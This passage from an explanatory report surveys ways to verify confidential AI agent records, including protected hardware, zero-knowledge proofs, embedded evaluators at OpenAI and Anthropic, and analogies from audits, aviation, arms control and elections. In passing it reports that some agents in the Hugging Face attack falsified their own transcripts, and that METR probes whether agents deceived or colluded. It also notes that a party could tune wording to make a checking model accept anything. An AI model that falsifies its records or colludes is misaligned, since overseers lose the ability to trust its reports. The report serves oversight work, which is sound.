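However, she can read all 1,200 complaints, and so can anyone who steals her key. If a customer asks the retailer to erase his complaint, the retailer has to rely on her to delete her copy. The two could split the key so that decryption needs both of them. The retailer could then refuse again, but she would know which complaint it had refused to open.

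### Running an agreed check inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its memory. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs the hash. This signed statement, called a remote attestation, lets someone elsewhere confirm exactly which program is running.

In 2026, designers of a scheme called "auditor in a box" proposed putting a language model inside such hardware to answer agreed questions about private data. The model is one that anyone can download and examine. For the refund agent, the scheme could work as follows:

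1. The retailer and the reviewer write a plan that fixes the inputs, the instructions to the model, any other code and the form of the answer. Both sign it.
2. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the box will run this plan.
3. The retailer encrypts the 1,130 complaints behind its approvals with a key that only the box can use.
4. The box decrypts them, and the model judges whether each one gives a reason that the refund policy accepts.
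5. The box releases the total and nothing else.

Ordinary code can enforce the last step, which limits how much information gets out even if the model misbehaves. The limit can be counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A separate answer for each complaint would release 1,130 bits. A total can only be a number from 0 to 1,130, so it releases far less:

```
log2(1,131) = 10.1 bits
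```

Repeated questions weaken this protection. If the reviewer asks for the total for all customers and then for all customers except one, the difference is that customer's figure. One of the designers' example plans sets a minimum group size of three for reports, but both of these groups are far larger. The plan should therefore also limit the number of questions.

The model will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags a complaint, the retailer can appeal by giving the box more context or proposing a second question that would settle the matter. The designers believe this can resolve nearly any dispute, since a wrongly flagged party has both the evidence and a reason to produce it. But if the model accepts a complaint that gives no reason for a refund, the mistake favours the retailer, who has no incentive to object, so the reviewer never finds out. The designers suggest reducing such misses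 by making the model quick to flag things. The reviewer could also estimate how many remain by running the same plan on complaints whose correct answers she knows.

Because the model is public, a dishonest retailer could experiment on its own computers until it finds wording that makes the model accept anything, then add that wording to the complaints. Proposed defences include having the box choose at random among several models when it runs, and letting each side add a filter that the other can't inspect. For the refund agent, the plan should also make the box compare each complaint with its commitment in the log, which would reveal text added in November to a complaint from September.

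In October 2025, researchers showed with the TEE.fail attack that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys used to sign these attestations. The server should therefore be somewhere that neither the retailer nor the reviewer can reach.

Even a perfect box shows only that the agreed check ran on the data that went in. It can't show that the retailer has no other complaints or that no second agent is at work. For AI companies, the designers propose combining the box with an outside evaluator. She would first work inside the company, with access to its data and part of its code, and decide which questions matter. She would turn them into checks that run regularly and perhaps release one bit a week. She would return from time to time to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions.

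They also propose using the box for monitoring. An AI company would store customers' conversations in a form that only the box could decrypt, and the box would block any search outside an agreed scope. The company could then look for attempts to build biological weapons across many conversations, but it couldn't quietly search for political opinions. The box also logs each plan, signature, verdict and appeal without the underlying data, and that log would be evidence that the company had kept its searches within the scope.

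Only a prototype exists so far. It runs example plans in real protected hardware, but anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data. Nobody with a motive to break it has tested it yet.

### Proving a property without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. It relies on mathematics, so the reviewer needs no special chip.

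Suppose the retailer wants to prove that the approval record and the payment record are for the same customer, without revealing who it is. In a toy version, the gateway computes a customer's fingerprint by multiplying 2 to the power of the customer's number by 3 to the power of a random number, then keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The customer is number 5, and the random numbers for the two records are 7 and 3.

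```
Approval:   2^5 × 3^7 = 69,984    remainder 18
Payment:    2^5 × 3^3 =    864    remainder 13
```

The reviewer sees only 18 and 13. The retailer then tells her the difference between the two random numbers, which is 4, and she uses it to get from one fingerprint to the other:

```
13 × 3^4 = 1,053    remainder 18
```

The result matches because the customer's part is the same in both fingerprints. The reviewer still can't tell who the customer is, because customer 1, with the random numbers 2 and 9, would have produced the same two fingerprints and passed the same check.

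With such small numbers, the retailer could cheat by searching for a power of 3 that connects two different customers. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to do this. A full zero-knowledge proof would also keep the 4 secret.

The retailer could use similar methods to prove that each hidden amount was within the approver's limit, that the 1,130 amounts add up to the total in its accounts, or that a record belongs to a Merkle tree without revealing which record it is.

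All these proofs start from the gateway's record, and no calculation on that record can reveal what happened before the gateway wrote it. If the gateway wrote "approved" after a session timed out, a proof about that false record can still be valid, just as a signature on it can.

The reviewer also has to read the statement carefully. A program that compares each amount with the approver's November limit will produce valid proofs about the wrong limit, since the claim concerns July to September.

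Proofs about sums and limits are practical today, but proving each step a language model took to judge a complaint takes far more computing, which is one reason to use protected hardware there. The retailer probably needs neither a proof nor protected hardware for its amounts and limits, because it can show them to a reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential. A proof is more useful when the reviewer is a competitor or when the retailer wants to publish a result that anyone can check.

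### Reading on the owner's premises

The older solution is for the developer to let the reviewer read the content but control what the reviewer can take away. The Illinois act lets AI developers do this with their auditors, and OpenAI did it when METR and Redwood Research reviewed its system for monitoring agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed there.

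A reviewer under such rules can follow a lead from one document to the next, which no agreed check allows. But she can't show anyone else what she read. If the rules let her take notes, she should write down the hash of each long document she relied on. A second reviewer could later ask for the same document and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

Time can restrict a reviewer as much as the rules do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were first given two days on site at OpenAI, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. METR had set out what such work needs in a post of 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the post and reports that METR thinks a full investigation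 could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

METR wants investigators to find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. The access it asks for differs in how much it exposes:

- **Running the models involved**, to see whether they misbehave again in similar situations. The investigators see the models' answers but don't need a copy of the models.
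- **Complete transcripts or environments**, to reconstruct the incident. Here the investigators read everything.
- **Interviews with staff.**
- **Automated searches of the training data**, for example to count similar incidents during training. A search can return a count, so the investigators need not read the data.

For the deepest investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain models without certain data to see what effect those data had.

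Interviews are hard to control because an employee may mention something the company never meant to share. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted there, objects that employees help outsiders find their blind spots and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

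Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms, which let Apollo report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule has some merit because an employee's informal remark is weak evidence for a finding, but it also lets OpenAI delay or block a true statement that only its staff can confirm.

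### Levels of access and confidentiality

A developer can also give different evaluators different access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, so developers have set their own levels. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

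| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR is in the third tier, and six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

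The tier determines what a reader can infer when an evaluator publishes nothing. In the first tier, the evaluator may have found nothing wrong, or Anthropic may have refused permission to publish.

The evaluator then has to protect what it learns. In a February 2026 post, METR described six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the most restricted level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Staff must also avoid confirming that they lack access to a model. If they denied having access to one model but stayed silent about another, a listener could infer that they had access to the second.

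METR puts the confidentiality level at the start of document and channel names so that nobody has to remember it. It rehearses awkward questions with new staff and keeps a log of slips and near misses. A developer could ask to see that log as evidence that the measures operate. However, silos leave fewer colleagues able to check a researcher's reading of the evidence.

The precautions are reasonable because an evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

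### A public summary of a private report

Most people will see only what the evaluator publishes. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication for information only and had no right to approve the report.

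The report opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers the judgment of someone who saw the redacted material.

METR acknowledges limits to this statement. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without being mentioned. Any company could also have withdrawn from the exercise before approving the use of its information, and the public would not have known that it had taken part. METR also says it was slower to object to redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies.

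METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give readers more information. Anthropic writes the reports, and METR checks the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence separately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* itemises some of the non-public evidence: a version of the report with five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers know which conclusions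 they can check themselves.

The terms for the review of OpenAI's monitoring were tighter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so a reader can't tell whether anything was removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

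### Whether developers should be able to redact

Developers have good reasons for wanting a right to redact. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. For example, describing a gap in a monitoring system before the company has closed it helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Evaluators can also misjudge what is secret, so it makes sense for the company to check a draft. A company that can't remove anything from the published report will probably show the evaluator less.

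The objection is that the developer has an interest in the result. According to CNA, a person familiar with past reviews said information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A redaction can therefore protect a real secret and still remove the evidence readers most need. The company also chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which gives evaluators a reason not to dispute every passage. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers.

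A middle position allows the developer to redact material but also allows the evaluator to say whether the redactions affected the conclusion. Agreements differ in how much the evaluator can say.

| Review | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | Whether it mattered to the conclusions |
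| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrowly defined categories | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

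Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes this right as essential to the pilot. METR made a similar proposal on 14 October 2026, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR's proposal for alignment assessments, also from October, concerns how much an evaluator sees before any redaction. These assessments would survey how a developer's models might act against the developer's intentions. As Mother Jones quotes it, evaluators would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including to training code. OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers less. Its first phase concerns misbehaviour in a single large training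 run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. A redaction statement can't make up for this kind of limit, because the evaluator doesn't know what she was unable to see and can list only what she asked for and didn't get.

An evaluator can also describe the redactions by type. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from the public report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they can judge whether material of those types is likely to matter.

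The refund agent's reviewer could write a statement of the same sort for the public version of her report:

> The retailer removed nine passages, seven that describe customers and two that describe how the gateway works. I have read all nine. One of them supports my finding that no other key can issue refunds, so readers cannot check that finding.

She could also print a fingerprint of the full report in the public version. A court or regulator that later obtains the full report could then confirm that nobody has changed the text since. The fingerprint should be a commitment rather than a plain hash. The public version already contains most of the text, so anyone could guess the contents of a short gap and check each guess against a plain hash.

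## How other fields inspect what they may not disclose

AI developers and their evaluators are still arguing about who may read confidential material and who may publish it. Accountants, accident investigators, weapons inspectors and election officials have already settled similar arguments, sometimes through a law or treaty. Their rules don't transfer directly to agent records, because each depends on conditions that a retailer or an AI company may not meet.

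### Company audits

An auditor reads contracts, payrolls and board minutes that outsiders never see, then publishes an opinion of a few pages. If managers refuse to show her something important, she must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

An auditor's working papers record what she tested in the confidential files, what she found and how she reached her published opinion. The public can't read them, but a regulator's inspectors can. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, a firm's working papers must be detailed enough to support its conclusions, and the firm must keep them for at least seven years. After closing the file, the firm may add a paper if it records the date, the author's name and the reason, but it may not remove one. Under *Section 5097* of the California Business and Professions Code, an accountant who failed to document work is presumed not to have done it, unless she rebuts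 the presumption with other evidence.

The audit regulator, the PCAOB, also keeps some things confidential. Its public inspection reports refer to an audited company as "Issuer A" or similar. It keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then.

Some reports go only to specified readers. A SOC 2 report, for example, is meant for customers and others who know enough about the supplier's system to interpret it. A customer who receives one usually can't pass it on, so her own customers have to take her word for what it contains.

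For years, Chinese authorities kept PCAOB inspectors from seeing the working papers of firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities reached an agreement in August 2022, and inspectors read complete working papers in Hong Kong that autumn. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined. Secrecy had kept investors from learning of these deficiencies, though it may not have caused them.

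The refund agent's reviewer could work as an auditor does if she may keep working papers and an institution can inspect them. The Illinois act allows rules against notes and copies, and such rules would stop her from keeping working papers. A second reviewer who applied California's presumption would then have to treat much of her work as not done. AI evaluators also have no inspector with powers comparable to those of the PCAOB, which can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

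### Cockpit voice recorders

A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, radio calls, warnings and engine noise. When the United States made the recorders compulsory in the 1960s, pilots accepted being recorded at work on the understanding that the recordings would be used to investigate accidents. Early models kept only the last 30 minutes, and a crew could erase the tape after a safe landing.

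Congress added legal protection for cockpit recordings in 1982. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, may not publish any part of the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript that it decides are relevant, either at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it places most of its other factual reports in the public file. The pilots and the airline cannot veto the release of a passage.

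Other rules limit how people can use the recording. The U.S. Code lets a court admit unpublished parts as evidence only under seal. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) allows staff to be disciplined for releasing recordings without authorisation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, may not use a recording to fine them or act against their licences.

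When crash investigators publish a transcript instead of the recording, families are spared the voices of people about to die, and the public can still read the words that explain the crash. But a transcript leaves out tone, which can reveal fatigue or confusion, so readers have to trust the investigators about that and about which passages were relevant.

The arrangement ran into problems because recorders overwrite old audio. In July 2017 an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them as the crew aborted the landing. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the aircraft had flown again and the recorder had overwritten the conversation, so investigators never heard how the pilots made the mistake. In 2018 the NTSB asked for recorders that hold 25 hours,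 and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwritten recordings.

The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording length from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. Congress has separately ordered airlines to refit their existing airliners by May 2030. Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution, and some said crews would talk less freely. Others pointed out that a longer recording would capture earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

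The Air Line Pilots Association objected that the law binds the NTSB but doesn't stop airlines from disclosing recordings, according to One Mile at a Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*. The FAA replied that nobody had reported the agency misusing a recording, and that the needs of investigators outweighed the privacy concerns. It also acknowledged that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the airline gets it back, which was the unions' concern. The case for longer recordings is strong, but the safeguards for pilots have not been strengthened to match.

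The retailer's employees who approve refunds are in the same position as the pilots. If managers use the gateway's timings to discipline them, the employees will change how they work to make their timings look better, and the timings will lose their value as evidence. The retailer should decide in advance who may use the timings and for what. But a promise in a staff handbook is weaker than the pilots' protection, because a court could order the retailer to hand over the records.

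The aviation model also depends on an outsider taking custody of the whole recording soon after the event. A retailer that first notices six unmatched payouts in October could find, as Air Canada did, that the useful part of the recording is gone.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets a member state that suspects another of a violation demand an inspection of any site in that country. The site may hold legitimate secrets, such as the formula of a medicine or the design of a missile. To protect them, the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* provides for managed access, in which the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors will see.

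To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover equipment with a shroud and log off computers;
- restrict laboratory tests to whether certain listed chemicals are present;
- have the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

When inspectors choose the rooms, the host can't tell which ones to clean up. This protection is limited if the inspectors see only a few. If a host has hidden something in one of 20 rooms and the inspectors pick five at random, they have a 25 per cent chance of opening the right one.

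A host that covers an object must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, the host might lift part of the shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may protect national security, but it may not use this right to conceal a violation. Inspectors may not seek clearly irrelevant information or keep irrelevant material they happen to collect. They must assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, so they will report a host that covers too much.

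A guilty host could use the time spent negotiating to remove evidence. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so it can have five days or more of warning. The annex therefore requires the host to start logging vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, and the inspectors take over the logging when they reach the perimeter. A full day can still pass between the warning and the first log entry.

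The restricted laboratory test can miss banned chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not list. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. The convention already banned any toxic chemical made as a weapon, but its lists did not include Novichoks until 2020, so a test that reported only listed chemicals could have come back negative.

The main problem with these rules has been disuse, which leaves them little power to deter cheating. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria after a suspected chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. No state had requested one in the convention's first two decades, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied.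 Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing will embarrass the accuser and clear the accused.

Managed access would suit agent records well if the reviewer's contract gave the retailer the host's duty. A retailer that withheld a complaint would then have to offer another way to settle the reviewer's doubt, such as a copy with the name covered or an interview with the approver. The arrangement would also need an equivalent of the vehicle log, so the retailer should suspend deletion and give the reviewer the number of records and the latest hash before the two sides start to negotiate. The reviewer should use her access occasionally even when nothing seems wrong, since customers learn little from an inspection right that nobody uses.

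### Nuclear warheads

Inspectors of nuclear warheads are not allowed to see the warheads. Past treaties avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers instead. According to *Scientists developing a novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), the United States and Russia cut their reported stockpiles from more than 60,000 warheads to about 16,000 without anyone verifying what the warheads contained. A treaty that covered warheads in storage would need such a check, because a country could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep the real weapons.

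One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures radiation from the object, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or a red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host must be sure the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure nobody has rigged it to show green. The inspector's task is harder because the machine will probably stay with the host between inspections. Both tasks become harder as the machine becomes more complicated.

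From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system to check that an object contained plutonium, in at least a minimum mass and within set limits on its composition. An inspected country that knows such thresholds also knows which substitutes would pass. Comparing each object with a genuine warhead is harder to fool, but it requires a measurement that would normally reveal the warhead's design.

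In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to compare two objects without measuring the secret. In a marble game that illustrates the idea, a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is 37. The two sides agree on a total of 100.

1. In private, the host puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets.
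2. The inspector decides at random which cup goes into which bucket.
3. The host pours in the cups, and the inspector counts the buckets.

The inspector counts 100 marbles in each bucket. She learns nothing about the secret number, because if it had been 20, the host would have started with 80 in each bucket and she would still have counted 100.

Suppose the second cup is a fake with only 30 marbles. If the host puts 63 in both buckets, one total will be 93 and the inspector will notice. The host's best chance is to put 63 in one bucket and 70 in the other, and hope that the inspector pairs the fake cup with the bucket of 70.

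| Inspector's choice | Genuine cup | Fake cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cup into the bucket with 63 | 37 + 63 = 100 | 30 + 70 = 100 | The fake passes |
| Genuine cup into the bucket with 70 | 37 + 70 = 107 | 30 + 63 = 93 | The inspector detects it |

The fake passes half the time in one round. Over five rounds with fresh buckets and fresh choices, it rarely does:

```
(1/2)^5 = 1/32 = 3.1 per cent
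```

A host caught this way also reveals more of the secret than an honest host would, because the inspector now knows that the cups differ by seven marbles.

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles, and detectors take the place of the buckets. The detectors need no electronics and record some of the neutrons as visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes them to the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. If the inspected object matches a genuine warhead, every detector ends up with the count it would have shown with nothing in the beam.

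Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using blocks of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They could confirm that two objects matched and detect objects that differed significantly. Small differences would go undetected, because the number of bubbles in each detector varies by chance. They aimed for 1,191 bubbles per detector, and a count of that size typically varies by about 35 (its square root), or 3 per cent.

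They also worked out the odds for ten objects. A host replaces nine with fakes and prepares nine false detector sets to match. The host escapes if the inspector happens to assign the one true set to the one genuine object. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test is assumed to miss one time in ten:

```
1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19
```

That is a 19 per cent chance of escape, and a second independent round would cut it to about 4 per cent.

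The host may still worry that a faulty setup has recorded something secret. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes one remedy. Before either side looks at the detectors, someone photographs them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private. If the host releases them, the inspector compares them with the photographs to check that nothing has changed. An AI company could similarly give an evaluator a commitment to its full data, then screen the data in private before the evaluator reads them. The company could still refuse to release the data, but the evaluator could detect any changes to data it did release.

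The method has two large gaps. It needs at least one warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses. It also can't find warheads that the host never declared, a problem that Glaser and Goldston call very important but don't address.

No arms treaty has used the protocol, and no inspection technique helps if the host can refuse the inspection. Russia had stopped allowing inspections by 2023 under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

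For agents, comparing with a reference is useful for showing that two things are the same. A supplier could show that the model now answering the retailer is the one an evaluator tested in July without revealing the model, provided the evaluator can tie the comparison to the running system. The comparison doesn't help with 1,130 approvals that differ from one another. For those, the protected hardware that can count acceptable complaints is an information barrier of the older kind, and both sides have to trust the hardware.

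### Election audits

The losers of an election must be able to check the result without anyone learning how a particular person voted. Ballots are secret because a voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote or be punished for it. Election officials therefore separate who acted from what they decided, two facts that the refund gateway has to keep together.

Where voters use paper ballots, officials record each voter's name and then hand out a ballot with no name on it. Afterwards they compare the number of names with the number of ballots, which can expose missing or extra ballots without linking any ballot to a person. Machines count the votes, and officials store the paper ballots in numbered batches.

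In a risk-limiting audit, people compare a random sample of paper ballots with the voting machines' records. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in November 2017. Counties there submit their machine records before officials roll dice in public to choose the ballots, so nobody can adjust a record after learning that it will be checked.

A small sample can be enough. Suppose a machine count gives one candidate 55,000 votes and the other 45,000. For the winner to be wrong, the machines must have misread at least 5,000 of the 100,000 ballots, or 5 per cent. If they had, a random sample of 59 ballots would rarely match the machine records perfectly:

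```
0.95^59 = 0.048
```

That leaves less than a 5 per cent chance that a wrong result would go uncorrected. If the sample turns up too many errors, officials examine more ballots, up to a full hand count. If they can't find a selected ballot, they commonly count it as the error most damaging to the reported winner.

Ballot secrecy weakened when officials published more detailed election records. If only one person in a precinct votes by a certain method, a table of results by precinct and method reveals that person's vote. In May 2024 a Texas news site published what it said was the ballot of a former state party chairman. Reporters at Votebeat and The Texas Tribune confirmed that public records could be used to identify some voters' ballots, and the state then told counties to redact more information.

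The number of people exposed by publishing individual records can be small. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse estimated that publishing every ballot record from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, would reveal a choice made by at most 0.17 per cent of the roughly 2.1 million voters, or about 3,500 people. The county's existing tables exposed up to 0.05 per cent, or about 1,000.

The retailer could protect its customers in much the same way, because the reviewer needs to know that each refund went to a real customer with a real order but rarely needs the customer's name. It can't do the same for its approvers, because unless someone can link an approval to employee A-17, nobody can check her limit or ask her why she approved it.

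Two other conditions are hard for the retailer to meet. Election auditors have paper records that voters could check and no software can rewrite. The retailer's closest equivalent is the processor's ledger, which covers payments but not decisions. Election auditors also need to find only errors large enough to change the winner, whereas a single unapproved payout disproves the retailer's claim. A random sample of 59 of the 1,136 large payouts would have only about a 27 per cent chance of including any of the six unmatched ones.

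### Where agents are different

Agents produce far more material than most of these inspectors handle. One person can listen to a 25-hour cockpit recording in about three working days, but METR needed AI agents to read through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Somebody must then check the software that did the reading, a step that aviation doesn't have.

Agents also change quickly. The refund agent changed models halfway through the quarter, whereas a warhead that matched the reference in July will still match it in September unless somebody tampers with it. If an arrangement takes days to negotiate, as managed access does, the inspector may end up examining a system that is no longer in use.

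The most serious difference is that an agent may be able to influence its own record. A pilot can switch off a recorder but can't change the conversation it plays back, and a chemical drum has no influence over its label. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. An inspector in any of the five fields would look first for a dishonest owner, but an honest owner who hands over every file can unknowingly mislead the inspector if an agent has falsified its record.

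### Who sees, publishes and withholds

| Field | Who sees the raw content | What becomes public | Who may withhold | What follows from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | The auditor. The regulator's inspectors see her working papers | The opinion, though some reports go only to specified readers | The company from the public, but not from its auditor | A qualified opinion or none. If inspectors can't see the working papers, a possible trading ban |
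| Cockpit recorders | Investigators, and the airline once it gets the recording back | Relevant parts of the transcript | The NTSB must withhold the audio | No penalty, because the law requires it. The public relies on the investigators' selection |
| Chemical weapons | Inspectors, except for what the host covers | Little. The report goes to member states | The host, for matters unrelated to chemical weapons | The host must resolve the doubt another way, and the report describes its cooperation |
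| Nuclear warheads (proposed) | The host alone | Whatever the treaty allows. The inspector learns only whether the objects match | The host, for all design data | No penalty for hiding the design. Without the comparison, the warhead remains unverified |
| Elections | Officials and auditors, and in some places the public, without voters' names | Totals and audit results, and in some places ballot records | Officials, for ballots that could identify a voter | A ballot that auditors can't examine counts against the reported winner and may lead to a larger sample |

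## Testing the evidence and writing the finding

The refund agent's reviewer now has the processor's ledger, the gateway's log and whatever confidential content the retailer lets her read. She should test them in a fixed order, because a mistake in an early step can invalidate the later ones. If she draws a sample from an incomplete list, for example, a clean result is not evidence about the payouts missing from that list.

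1. Confirm the scope and population. She checks that the claim and the period are in writing and gets the list of 1,136 large payouts directly from the processor.
2. Verify integrity and source. She recomputes the log's hashes, checks the signatures and compares the final count and hash with the ones the retailer sent her when the quarter closed.
3. Reconcile. She matches each payout to an earlier approval and looks up the 70 denied requests in the ledger.
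4. Draw the sample herself, at random.
5. Inspect or reperform each item. To inspect an approval, she reads the stored records behind it. To reperform it, she does the control's work again, for example by using the dated list of limits to work out whether employee A-17 could approve $900.
6. Treat exceptions. She finds out what caused each deviation and decides how to count any item she could not examine.
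7. Grade how well the evidence supports each part of the claim.
8. State the limits of the finding.

She also has to define a deviation before she starts, or the retailer could argue about each awkward case as it came up. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), part of an audit guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, requires this. For the refund agent, a sampled approval is a deviation if the named employee lacked the authority to give it, if the amount or recipient on the screen differed from the one paid, or if no employee made the decision, as when a fault records a timed-out session as an approval. This definition doesn't cover whether the employee thought about the request, which needs a separate test.

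HUD OIG treats offices with significantly different controls as separate populations. The reviewer does the same with the two models, drawing 59 approved payouts from the 520 before the model changed on 14 August and 59 from the 610 after it. Before the draw, the retailer gives her a hash of each numbered list. She then uses the next number from a public randomness beacon to choose the items, so the retailer can't alter the chosen records in advance and she can show that she didn't hand-pick them.

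### Why 59 items

The number comes from the same calculation as the sample of 59 ballots in an election audit. If a share p of the approvals are deviations, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants the smallest n for which this chance is 5 per cent or less:

```
(1 - p)^n ≤ 0.05

p = 5 per cent:   0.95^58  = 0.0510     0.95^59  = 0.0485     n = 59
p = 1 per cent:   0.99^298 = 0.05004    0.99^299 = 0.04954    n = 299
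```

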